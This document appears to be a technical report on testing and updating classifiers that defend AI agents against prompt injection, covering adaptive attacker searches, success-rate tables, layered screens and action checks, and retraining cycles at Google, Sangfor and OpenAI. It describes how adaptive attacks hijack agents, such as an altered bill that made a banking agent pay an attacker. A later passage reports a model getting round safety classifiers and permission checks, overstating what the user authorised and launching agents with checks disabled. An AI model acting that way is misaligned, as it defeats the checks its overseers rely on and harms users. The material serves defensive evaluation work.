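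Ma and colleagues describe a case in which the user asks a banking agent to pay a bill that an attacker has altered. PIGuard removed nearly all of the static attack, which addressed the agent directly. It let the adaptive version through unchanged because every line looked like part of an invoice, and the agent paid the attacker. More training on text that addresses the agent wouldn't help, since the altered bill contains none. The evidence of fraud is outside the text, for instance in a list of the accounts that the user normally pays.

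### An attacker who learns only whether the attack worked

Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less access. It can put text in one place that the agent will read, such as a hotel review, but doesn't know what the user will ask or which defence is present. It learns only how often the text *x* works:

*S*(*x*) = Σ 1[the agent carries out *g* in case *c*, given *x*], summed over all cases *c*

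Each case is a different user request that leads the agent to read the same review. A language model receives the five best texts so far with their success counts, suggests why they worked or failed, and writes a new one. After six rounds, the program keeps the model's best text.

The researchers tested ten defences and five agents on 389 cases from AgentDojo. The table shows the results for PIGuard, which blocked the static attack completely with all five agents.

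| Agent | Adaptive attack, no defence | Static attack, PIGuard | Adaptive attack, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 0% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0% | 0.8% |

The 28.0% for GPT-4o-mini is by far the highest figure, and that agent obeys most attacks when it has no defence. PIGuard cut the adaptive attacker's success by about half with GPT-4o-mini and by almost nine tenths with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The classifier did not provide the complete protection suggested by the static test, but it still stopped many adaptive attacks.

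PIGuard's result also depends on how the researchers ran it. They ran it on each sentence separately and deleted the sentences it flagged, so it never classified a whole bill. Scoring whole tool outputs could give a higher or lower figure.

The attack succeeded much more often when the user's request left more unspecified. Ma and colleagues sorted the requests by hand into three groups. With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified the action and all its details, 31.1% where the agent had to look up a detail such as the amount of a bill, and 54.2% where the user let outside content determine the action itself, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

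That last figure is 13 of 24 cases from only four user tasks, so the true rate could be far from 54%. On AgentDyn, only two of the three groups of tasks showed the same overall pattern. Still, users often make vague requests, so a test with only precise ones would probably make a classifier look better than it is.

The 28% is a lower bound on what an attacker with this access could achieve. It rose to 30.8% when the researchers doubled the number of rounds. The program also had to return a newly written text, even if an old one worked better. A real attacker would use the best text found, and a test should too. With the standard budget, the best of four earlier automated attacks reached only 18.1% against PIGuard, so a team that used one of those would have reported that the classifier was much safer.

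The result here is 28% or less, while Nasr and colleagues report 49–71% for PIGuard, probably for several reasons. Their search could use up to 800 queries for each pair of tasks and tailor the attack to one user request, while the attacker here needed one text that worked across many requests. The agents and tasks also differed. The classifier's scores may have contributed less, because they didn't help when Ma and colleagues supplied them.

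### How much the attacker gains by learning

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) isolates the effect of learning from earlier attempts. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another that is doing a job such as sorting support tickets. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers all of them, while the defender starts afresh each round. The benchmark has no separate classifier and the defender runs no real tools, so the success rates don't apply to a defended agent, but the same method can be used to test one.

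Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests altogether. In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0%, 0% and 1% of contests against the three defenders. By round 15, they had succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and the rates were still rising.

More rounds would raise these rates even if the attacker learned nothing, because it would have more chances to succeed. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison in which only some attackers could see their earlier attempts and the replies. With 15 attempts each, the attackers that could see this history succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while the others never succeeded. Running thousands of attacks generated in advance is therefore not equivalent to testing against an attacker who adapts.

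The choice of attacker matters about as much as the choice of defender. As an attacker, Opus succeeded in 16.8% of its contests across all three defenders, Gemini in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. Against each defender, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful attacks as the best attacker alone, though with three times the budget. Some models may do badly as attackers because they refuse to write attacks, which would make a defence look stronger than it is.

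Some specific weaknesses also didn't show up in the averages. When the task was to protect a previous user's password, attackers beat Opus in 9 of 15 contests and each of the other defenders in 1 of 15. A follow-up with 60 contests per defender confirmed the difference. The number of successes also rose from 108 under the main rules to 152 under a broader rule that counted protected text anywhere in the output.

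### How success grows with the number of attempts

If attempts were independent and each had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The same reasoning applies to false alarms in a long task.

Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 with 1, 10 and 100 attack attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results, and the table compares them with two simple models.

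| Attempts | Measured | All attempts independent | 37% of scenarios immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

Assuming that attempts are independent predicts the success rate fairly well for 10 attempts but badly for 100, probably because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. If attacks never succeeded in 37% of scenarios and each attempt had a 7.5% chance in the rest, the success rates would be those in the last column, which match the measurements almost exactly. Other patterns could also fit three numbers, so the match doesn't prove this explanation. But a single-attempt rate of 4.7% clearly doesn't mean that an attempt has a 4.7% chance of succeeding in every scenario.

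According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Gray Swan's benchmark used a fixed collection of attacks that Gray Swan had chosen because they worked on several models, so the attacker didn't adapt. People wrote the attacks for the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, in which more than 60,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded. The benchmark includes jailbreaks as well as injections.

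Anthropic also attacked the model in coding tasks, without additional safeguards, using Gray Swan's Shade, which does adapt. With the model's standard reasoning setting, the success rate rose from 0.7% after one attempt to 17.5% after 200. If every attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of success, the rate after 200 would have been about 75%. Differences between scenarios probably held the rate down again, even though the attacker could learn.

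In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, by contrast, the success rate rose from 0.3% in round 1 to 11.4% by round 15, while the formula that assumes independent attempts predicts 4.7%. The 0.3% figure comes from only three successes, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own, but the experiment on attackers' memory supports the same conclusion. The true rate can be higher than the formula predicts if learning matters more than the differences between scenarios, or lower if the differences matter more, so testers can reliably find the rate at 100 attempts only by making 100 attempts.

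Attacks succeed much less often against newer models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that 2.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But a model with a low average rate can still be vulnerable in some settings. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment, while on a graphical interface without additional safeguards, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

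### Whether real attackers have this much access

A company with a private classifier can argue that these tests are unrealistic because real attackers don't see its scores. The company can also limit how often an account uses the assistant and ban accounts that keep triggering alarms.

The point about scores doesn't apply to PIGuard, Prompt Guard or Protect AI, because anyone can download them. It does apply to a private classifier, but attackers can work without scores. The attacker that Ma and colleagues built had only success counts, and the contest participants saw no scores either. The participants did see the agent's reasoning and tool calls. A stranger who sends an invitation learns less than that, but someone testing an attack on their own account might see roughly as much.

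Limits on the number of requests would slow attackers more than stop them. In the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 21 to 46 queries, depending on the classifier. An assistant that allowed only 20 requests a day would delay such a search by a few days. A limit on each account also doesn't restrict an attacker who sends the same invitation to 10,000 people. Anthropic notes that a single planted text can compromise any agent that reads it. Even if only 0.8% of the attacks succeeded, the lowest rate for PIGuard in the table above, that attacker would hijack about 80 assistants.

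Bans are potentially more effective, because an attacker has to fail many times to learn. Jain and colleagues found some indirect support for this. When the defender remembered earlier rounds, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of contests, compared with 57.4% without that memory. But the defender was a model that saw the whole conversation, while a company would have to connect attempts across separate sessions and accounts.

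An attacker could avoid a ban by practising on a different system. Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attacks and found that they worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, but on a different model in only 12%. The rate for different models varied widely by pair. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 72% of trials and on Opus in 3%, so a company can't assume that attacks practised on another system will rarely work on its own.

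The objection therefore justifies adding a second test, but not skipping the first. In the second test, the attacker would see only outcomes, and the search would stop after a set number of alarms, such as ten, to represent a ban. This would estimate the risk from attackers who have to practise on the product itself. The first test, which gives the attacker scores and a large budget, would show what happens if someone obtains the classifier or finds a close substitute. Nasr and colleagues, who argue for testing against this stronger attacker, still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

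### What a test report should state

An attack success rate from an adaptive test can't be interpreted without the details below. The examples are for the calendar assistant.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier, threshold and false-positive rate | Version 8, threshold 0.4, alarms on 1% of harmless tool outputs |
| Agent | Model and version, tools, and what happens after an alarm |
| Access to each model | Scores from the classifier, actions only from the agent |
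| Attacker's knowledge | Knows that there is a classifier, but not what the user will ask |
| Where the text can go | Event descriptions of up to 2,000 characters |
| Attackers | Searches with two different language models, and three people for two days |
| Budget | 200 agent runs per scenario, three separate searches, and the cost of computation |
| Rule for success | No alarm, and the invoices reach the outside address |
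| How successes were checked | A program inspected the mailbox and a person read each attack |
| Unit | 80 scenarios, each counted as lost after one success |
| Results by number of attempts | Rates after 1, 10, 100 and 200 attempts, with 95% intervals |
| Results by type of scenario | Separate rates for each attacker goal and for precise and vague requests |
| Comparison | The static attacks, and the same search with the classifier switched off |

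The choice of which attacks to count needs particular care when an agent doesn't always reach the planted text. In its browser tests, Anthropic measures successes as a share of the attacks the model encountered, because different models visit different pages. Counting every planted attack would make a model that misses pages look safer.

If the attacker never succeeds, the report should give the number of scenarios and the attacker's budget instead of calling the classifier robust. With no successes in 80 independent scenarios, that attacker's true success rate could still be nearly 4%, and a better attacker might succeed much more often. Nasr and colleagues argue that testers can't prove a defence works, only try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

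## Measuring what the classifier adds to a complete agent

An agent may ignore attacks that its classifier misses, so the risk of a hijack is usually lower than the classifier's miss rate. The difference depends on whether the agent and the classifier fail on the same attacks. To measure it, a team has to run the complete agent with and without the classifier.

### When two layers fail on the same attacks

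Suppose a team sends 1,000 injected invitations to the calendar assistant. With the classifier off, the assistant follows the injected instructions in 100 of them. The classifier, tested separately, misses 100 of the 1,000. Each layer stops 90% of the attacks, but the number that get past both depends on how many invitations are in both groups of 100.

| Failures of the two layers | Misses among the 100 attacks the assistant would follow | Attack success rate |
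|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 1% |
| Partly shared | 40 | 4% |
| Identical | 100 | 10% |

The rate could even fall below 1% if the classifier happened to be especially good at catching the attacks that the assistant follows.

If the agent follows a share *a* of attacks, the classifier misses a share *m*, and ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure, the share that gets past both is

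*am* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*m*(1 − *m*))

In the example this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of one third gives four times the risk that independence would.

Failures overlap when the same feature of an attack defeats both layers. The altered bill that Ma and colleagues describe got past both PIGuard and the agent because it looked like an ordinary invoice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, argues that an attack has to defeat auto mode's two layers independently, because one reads incoming text and the other checks outgoing actions. Reading different inputs probably reduces the overlap but doesn't make the failures independent. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the action check may miss a payment to the wrong account because it looks ordinary, just as PIGuard missed the altered bill.

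### Setting up the comparison

The two runs need the same agent, tasks and attacks. If *a* is the attack success rate without the classifier and *b* is the rate with it, the share of otherwise successful attacks that the classifier stopped is 1 − *b*/*a*. This share can be much lower than the ordinary detection rate. In the "partly shared" row, the classifier detects 90% of all attacks but only 60% of those that would have hijacked the assistant.

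Replaying a fixed list of attacks in both runs tends to overstate how much the classifier helps, especially if the testers chose the attacks because they hijack the unprotected agent. A second comparison should give the attacker the same budget to search for new attacks against each version of the agent. The attacks will then differ between the two runs, but each version will face the strongest attacks this attacker can find against it.

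Testing a product with both a screen and an action check requires four runs: neither layer, the screen alone, the action check alone, and both. The first and last runs alone can't show whether one layer provides all the added protection.

### What a screen adds in coding tasks

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported a comparison that isolates the effect of screening tool outputs. Gray Swan's Shade attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table shows results for a new version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. All the agents reasoned before acting. The "stopped" column is calculated from the two attempt rates.

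| Agent | Successful attempts, no screen | Successful attempts, screen on | Working attacks stopped | Scenarios lost, no screen | Scenarios lost, screen on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 77% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 61% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 80% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 19% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

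The screen stopped four fifths of the working attacks on Opus 5, but only one fifth of those on Sonnet 5, and only 7% when Sonnet 5's reasoning was switched off. If the screen's failures were independent of the agent's, these shares would be about the same. The most likely explanation is that Sonnet 5 already resists the attacks that are easy to recognise, so the ones that succeed against it are mostly ones that the screen misses too. Another possibility is that the screen's warnings have less effect on Sonnet 5. Either way, a team that applied the Opus 5 figure to Sonnet 5 would badly overestimate its protection.

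The screen greatly reduced the number of successful attempts but protected very few scenarios from an attacker with 200 attempts. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, an attacker on Fable 5.1 would need about eight attempts on average to succeed with the screen and about two without it.

Anthropic considers this a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do so well, because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. The test may still overstate how much the screen helps. If Shade was trained only against unprotected agents, the screen would probably stop fewer attempts by an attacker who could also train against the screen.

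### A safeguard that made the agent easier to hijack

All the successful attacks listed for Fable 5.1 in that table hijacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a separate classifier to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for cyberattacks, and when it flags a request, the product can have Opus 4.8 answer instead. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the test. The overall rate implies that nearly nine in ten of the attacks that reached Opus 4.8 succeeded. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

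The requests Fable 5.1 answered may have contained weaker attacks, so this doesn't prove it would have resisted the rest. But a classifier against one kind of harm left the product more exposed to another, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

A static test did not reveal the problem. On 1,804 attacks collected from Gray Swan's contests, the success rate was 0.06% when the older model answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did. A team therefore needs to run its adaptive test on the whole product, with every other safeguard switched on.

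Changes like this also make it risky to compare rates from different system cards. With the older version of Shade and no screen, 0.56% of attack attempts on Opus 5 succeeded in the July card and 2.68% in the September card. The September test was the first to include answers from the replacement model, which handled 57% of the Opus 5 requests.

### Browser tests with two layers at once

Anthropic's browser tests compare an agent without extra safeguards to one in auto mode, which has both the screen and the action check. The agents ran in Claude Cowork, one of the company's agent products, and faced ten attempts per scenario. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always encountered the attack, and a program checked whether the attack had worked.

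| Agent and date of test | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios lost, no safeguards | Scenarios lost, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, September | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Fable 5, September | 6.04% | 0.09% | 18 of 110 | 1 of 110 |
| Opus 5, July | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Mythos 5, July | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
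| Opus 4.8, July | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

These are excellent results for auto mode as a whole, but they don't show how much either layer contributed. Cowork always runs the screen, so the version without safeguards exists only in the test. A Cowork user deciding whether to turn on auto mode would need a comparison between the screen alone and both layers, which neither card gives.

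### What zero successes in 129 scenarios can show

The zero for Opus 5 attracted the most attention, although The Decoder pointed out that it holds only with auto mode on. By the 3/*n* rule, no losses in 129 independent scenarios means the true share of such scenarios lost within ten attempts is probably below 2.3%. Counting all 1,290 attempts would wrongly lower that bound to 0.23%, because the ten attempts at each scenario are not independent.

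The bound applies only to similar scenarios and similar attackers. The September version of the test reused attacks from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7, so the attackers hadn't adapted to the newer models. Shade, which had trained on its scenarios, succeeded against the same Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios, even with the screen on. The coding test also didn't include the action check, so the two results don't contradict each other.

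Opus 5's zero is also weaker evidence about auto mode than it looks, because Opus 5 lost only 11 scenarios without safeguards. A version of auto mode that failed in a fifth of such scenarios would still have a 9% chance of preventing all 11 losses. The results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 are much better evidence, because those agents lost 81 and 71 scenarios without safeguards and auto mode prevented all but one of those losses.

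Developers and outsiders have both warned against reading too much into clean results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026), an outside researcher's tests of auto mode published in August, still calls prompt injection an unsolved problem.

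An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a choice, in 43% of the transcripts from a behavioural audit. That audit didn't measure injection, but if an agent is more careful when it suspects a test, the attack success rates in these tables could be too low, both with and without the classifier.

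### Graphical interfaces and other developers

Safeguards have helped less when the agent operates a graphical interface by looking at the screen and clicking. VentureBeat reports that a single attack attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The 200-attempt rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic used in later tests of this kind. If this test also had 14, attacks succeeded in three fewer scenarios with safeguards, too small a difference to say much about their true effect.

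The July card allows a cleaner comparison because it tests the screen alone, with Opus 4.8 in both settings. In coding, the screen cut successful attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%, stopping about 70% of the working attacks. On graphical interfaces, it cut them from 7.14% to 5.11%, or by about 28%, but the number of scenarios lost rose from seven to eight. Perhaps attacks are harder to recognise in a screenshot than in text. For Fable 5.1 on graphical interfaces, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded whether the screen was on or off.

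Few other developers have published figures like these. In February 2026, VentureBeat found no comparison of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 3 with safeguards on and off. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* later reported that indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time on average, depending on the version. These figures give only one rate for each version, so they don't show how much of the protection comes from a classifier.

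Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* tests each of four models without safeguards, with the original safeguards and with improved ones. This design is worth copying because it separates the gains from a better agent from the gains from better safeguards. But the improvements included both the classifiers and the product's response to an alarm, so the test doesn't isolate the classifiers.

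### Tasks completed, delay and cost

The sections on prompt injection in the July and September cards contain no figures on how many tasks the safeguards stop agents from completing, or how much time and money they add. A classifier that blocked everything would also score zero in the browser test, so a comparison needs to include ordinary tasks with no attack.

If the classifier reduces the share of ordinary tasks completed by *u* and the attack success rate by *v*, and a fraction *r* of tasks contain an attack, the number of ordinary tasks lost for each hijack prevented is

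(1 − *r*)*u* / (*rv*)

In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, adding PIGuard to Gemini 2.5 Pro cut ordinary task completion from 74% to 39% and the success rate of attack searches from 100% to 71%. If one task in 1,000 contained an attack of that quality, PIGuard would cause about 1,200 ordinary tasks to fail for every hijack it prevented, which few teams would accept. If it reduced task completion by one percentage point instead of 35, about 34 tasks would fail per prevented hijack, which could well be acceptable to stop someone from stealing invoices.

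Evaluations should measure task completion separately on tasks with an attack, because a good defence can raise it there. A hijacked agent often fails to finish the user's task, which may be why agents using ActGuard completed more of AgentDyn's attacked tasks than undefended agents did.

A team should measure delay over whole tasks, so that the measurement includes retries after false alarms. A few tasks may take far longer than the average suggests, so a report should give the delay for the slowest 5% as well as the median. If the classifier replaces requests for the user's approval, it may save time overall, because the fair comparison is with an agent that waits for a person to click.

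The cost of an action check depends mainly on how much text the model has to process. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens. If a team used Fable 5.2 to check actions, reading a 20,000-token transcript would cost 16 cents, and 50 such checks would cost $8 before any discount for text the model had already processed. A smaller model, a shorter transcript or a rule that skips harmless actions would reduce the cost considerably.

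### Whether a resistant agent still needs a classifier

As agents get better at resisting attacks, a classifier has fewer attacks left to stop but raises just as many false alarms. In the browser test, the share of attempts that succeeded without safeguards fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. A classifier that stopped the same share of working attacks for both would prevent about an eighth as many hijacks for the newer model, so its false alarms would interrupt about eight times as many tasks for each hijack prevented.

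Dropping the classifier is risky because an agent that resists one attacker may not resist a better one. In the September coding tests, 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded with the older version of Shade and 90.9% with the newer version, on the same 40 scenarios. The classifier cut the 90.9% to 18.2%, so a team that had removed it after the first result would have lost that protection.

A newer agent isn't always harder to hijack. Sonnet 5 came out before Opus 5 but resisted the newer version of Shade far better. Many teams also use agents that are less resistant than Anthropic's. On Gray Swan's collection of contest attacks, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash (the best model from another developer), and between 24% and 53% for most others.

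An agent that resists injection can still misuse its tools. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. A screen can't catch such misuse, so the argument for an action check doesn't depend on how well the agent resists injection.

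The argument for a screen varies by agent and setting. For Opus 5 in coding tasks, the screen stopped four fifths of the attacks that would have worked, which is a strong reason to keep it. For Fable 5.1 on graphical interfaces, it made no measurable difference, so it is worth running there only if its false alarms and delays are negligible.

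## Updating the classifier as new attacks appear

A classifier that isn't updated tends to get worse after release because attackers change their methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* measures this on chat prompts from 2023. A classifier trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for the ones that worked, and the researchers used the votes to simulate how often each would appear on a given day. Real jailbreaks and prompt injections may change faster or slower than these simulated jailbreaks.

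### The update cycle

Suppose the calendar assistant has just forwarded the invoices to the stranger. The team has to confirm why the classifier missed the invitation, generate related attacks and similar harmless examples, retrain the classifier, check that nothing else got worse, and release the new version gradually, keeping the old one ready in case of problems.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a similar cycle for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office products. Google learns of new attacks from its own testers, automated searches, outside researchers who earn rewards, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates a known one, and categorize it by technique and impact.

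Reproducing the attack and checking the recorded score also shows whether the fault is in the classifier, as it is here, or in the program that passes text to it.

Retraining takes time, so Google first applies fixes that need only a settings change, such as a text pattern to block or a rule about which tools may follow one another. For the invitation, the team could block the stranger's address within minutes. Google then has a model generate variants of the attack, splits them into training and validation sets, and retrains its classifiers. Finally, it attacks test accounts with and without the changed defence. Gavish gives no success rates and doesn't say how long a cycle takes.

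Before a new version can block anything, it should run silently on live traffic beside the old one. If the assistant reads 100,000 outputs a day, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.2% would be obvious within a day. The team can then switch 1% of accounts to the new version, then 10%, and watch for stopped tasks. A gradual release reveals new false positives far better than new misses because few outputs contain attacks, so the team has to test for misses on stored attacks beforehand.

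Retraining shifts the scores, so each version needs its own threshold, which the team should store with it. Going back to the old version would let the invitation through again, so the quick fix should stay in place until the new version has proved stable.

### Learning from a single example

A team may need only one example of a new attack to update its classifier. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six jailbreak techniques. For each technique, a language model generated 1,000 prompts that imitated an observed jailbreak but asked for something else. The researchers then retrained Llama Guard 2 on these prompts and ordinary chats, and reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

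Retraining the classifier using one observed example of each technique cut attack success by 99.6% on new prompts that used the same technique, and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as requests in Morse code where the original used a simpler cipher. Text patterns written by a language model also worked well against the original techniques, but lost much more of their effect on the altered versions. This supports using a pattern for the first few hours and a retrained classifier after that.

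Peng and colleagues assumed that the company could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards by reviewing the model's answers. Successful injections are harder to recognise, because the actions they cause, such as forwarding an invoice, can look like ordinary office work.

### How Sangfor's SESG works

Ming and colleagues describe SESG, the system that Sangfor uses to update its chat classifier. It handles new jailbreak techniques, which disguise familiar requests, and new kinds of harmful content, which may look like ordinary text. For new kinds of content, SESG gives each conversation *x* a novelty score:

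*s*(*x*) = (1/10) × Σ [1 − cos(φ(*x*), φ(*x*′))], summed over the 10 training samples *x*′ nearest to *x*

Here φ is a model that converts text to a list of numbers representing its meaning. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so the score is the average distance from *x* to its ten nearest neighbours in the training data.

SESG scores each training sample against the others and sets its cut-off at the 99th percentile of those scores. About 1% of conversations that closely resemble the training data would therefore exceed it. At 100,000 such conversations a day, that would be about 1,000 false leads, so SESG groups the conversations above the cut-off by similarity and shows security staff only groups of at least 30. The staff decide whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless new subject or noise.

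The score only supplements manual collection. Sangfor's staff gather new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and forums, and they learn of new kinds of harmful content mainly from customer reports.

Once staff have confirmed a threat and supplied at least 30 examples, language models generate about 4,000 samples, half of them harmful. For a jailbreak technique, a model works out the rewriting rules and applies them to both harmful and harmless plain requests, so that the classifier can't treat the rewriting itself as harmful. For a new kind of content, the harmless samples cover the same subject as the harmful ones. In the round on gambling, for example, the harmful samples include a question about which betting system is best, and the harmless ones include a question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money. Another model checks the format and label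 of every sample.

SESG then selects samples according to the deployed classifier's errors. The classifier labels each sample eight times, with some randomness. A sample counts as hard if any verdict is wrong or if the average confidence is 0.8 or lower. SESG keeps every hard sample. It adds one easy sample for every four hard ones on the label that the classifier handles badly, and one for every two on the other label.

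The deployed classifier flagged 67% of harmless role-play requests. The published totals imply that 1,104 harmless samples and 570 harmful ones were hard. SESG added 276 easy harmless samples and 285 easy harmful ones, for a total of 2,235.

Each round trains a new classifier from the original base model on the samples kept from all rounds. If a round goes badly, Sangfor can discard the result and nothing from it carries over. The next step depends on the new classifier's F1 score:

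| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | Generate new data |
| F1 of at least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Release |
| Anything else | More training by trial and error, with larger penalties for misses than for false alarms |

After a second failure, the security staff take over.

This release rule is fairly loose. F1 can stay the same while false alarms rise and misses fall, and a loss of 5 points in each of six rounds would add up to 30. In practice, the final score on each of the first five threats was within 0.6 points of the score in the round that introduced that threat.

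### What SESG achieved

A round takes about 16 hours: 2 for staff to confirm the threat and prepare examples, 5 to generate data, 3 to check it and 6 to train the classifier on eight GPUs. The extra training stage adds 8 hours. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat. Between April and June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that generated the samples were weak in that language.

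Sangfor had previously handled three or four threats a month, so the number it closed each month roughly doubled. The 16 hours start when staff begin to confirm a threat, so they don't include the time it went unnoticed.

F1 scores rose from 22–84 to 96–99 on the six threats that Ming and colleagues studied in detail. These scores may be slightly too high, because Sangfor seems to have used the same test sets to decide on releases.

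The researchers also reproduced three published jailbreak attacks that SESG had not trained on. The F1 scores were 94, 97 and 92, but these test sets contain no harmless text, so false alarms can't lower the scores. These scores correspond to detection rates of about 89%, 94% and 86%, up from 60%, 70% and 56% before the updates.

An ablation, which removes or changes one part of the system at a time, tested how the choice of samples affects the result:

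| Training samples | Gambling, detected | Gambling, false positives | Role-play, detected | Role-play, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (deployed classifier) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| All 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Hard samples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| More easy samples on the weak label | 96.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 1.4% |
| SESG's selection | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

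Training only on hard samples clearly hurts performance. Training on the samples SESG selects works about as well as training on the whole batch, since the gambling results differ by only seven detections and two false alarms. SESG's main benefit is that each round adds 32% to 44% fewer samples to the growing training set.

A second ablation removed the extra training stage, which Sangfor had needed in two of the six rounds. The stage raised F1 on the new threat from 92.7 to 96.7 in one round and from 93.5 to 98.4 in the other. In the latter round, however, it lowered F1 from 73.2 to 68.7 on a jailbreak technique that the classifier had not yet trained on.

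SESG screens single requests and single exchanges for jailbreaks and harmful content. Nobody has tested it on injections in an agent's tool outputs, and at least two parts would probably need changing. A calendar output with one injected sentence means nearly the same as the clean output, so its novelty score might be low unless the system scored short passages separately. Waiting for 30 similar cases would also not help against a malicious invitation written for one company's finance director.

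### OpenAI's loop for its Atlas browser

SESG starts after an attack has succeeded, whereas OpenAI tries to find attacks on its Atlas browser agent before anyone uses them. In December 2025, the company described an attacker model it had trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs a copy of the agent and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the injection several times before submitting a final version.

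OpenAI's attacker can see the agent's full reasoning, which outside attackers can't, so it may be able to find weaknesses before they do. It produced attacks that took tens or even hundreds of steps and used strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not found.

OpenAI trains the agent to ignore attacks that succeed, and has already released one retrained agent to all Atlas users. Staff also study the traces of these attacks to find and fix weaknesses in monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt, and other safeguards. When the company sees a new technique in real attacks, it can have its own attacker imitate the technique.

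OpenAI's post describes the loop but gives no attack success rates from before and after an update, so readers can't judge how well it works. He and colleagues showed that attackers trained this way also tend to reuse a few techniques, so a team still needs reports from outside. The same loop could supply training data for a classifier if the attacker were rewarded only for injections that hijacked the agent without the classifier detecting them.

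### Updating without a full retraining

AdaptiveGuard (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is a small jailbreak classifier that updates itself as soon as it receives an unfamiliar prompt. It measures how far the prompt's internal representation lies from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one, allowing for how much prompts normally vary. If both distances are large, it trains a few added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

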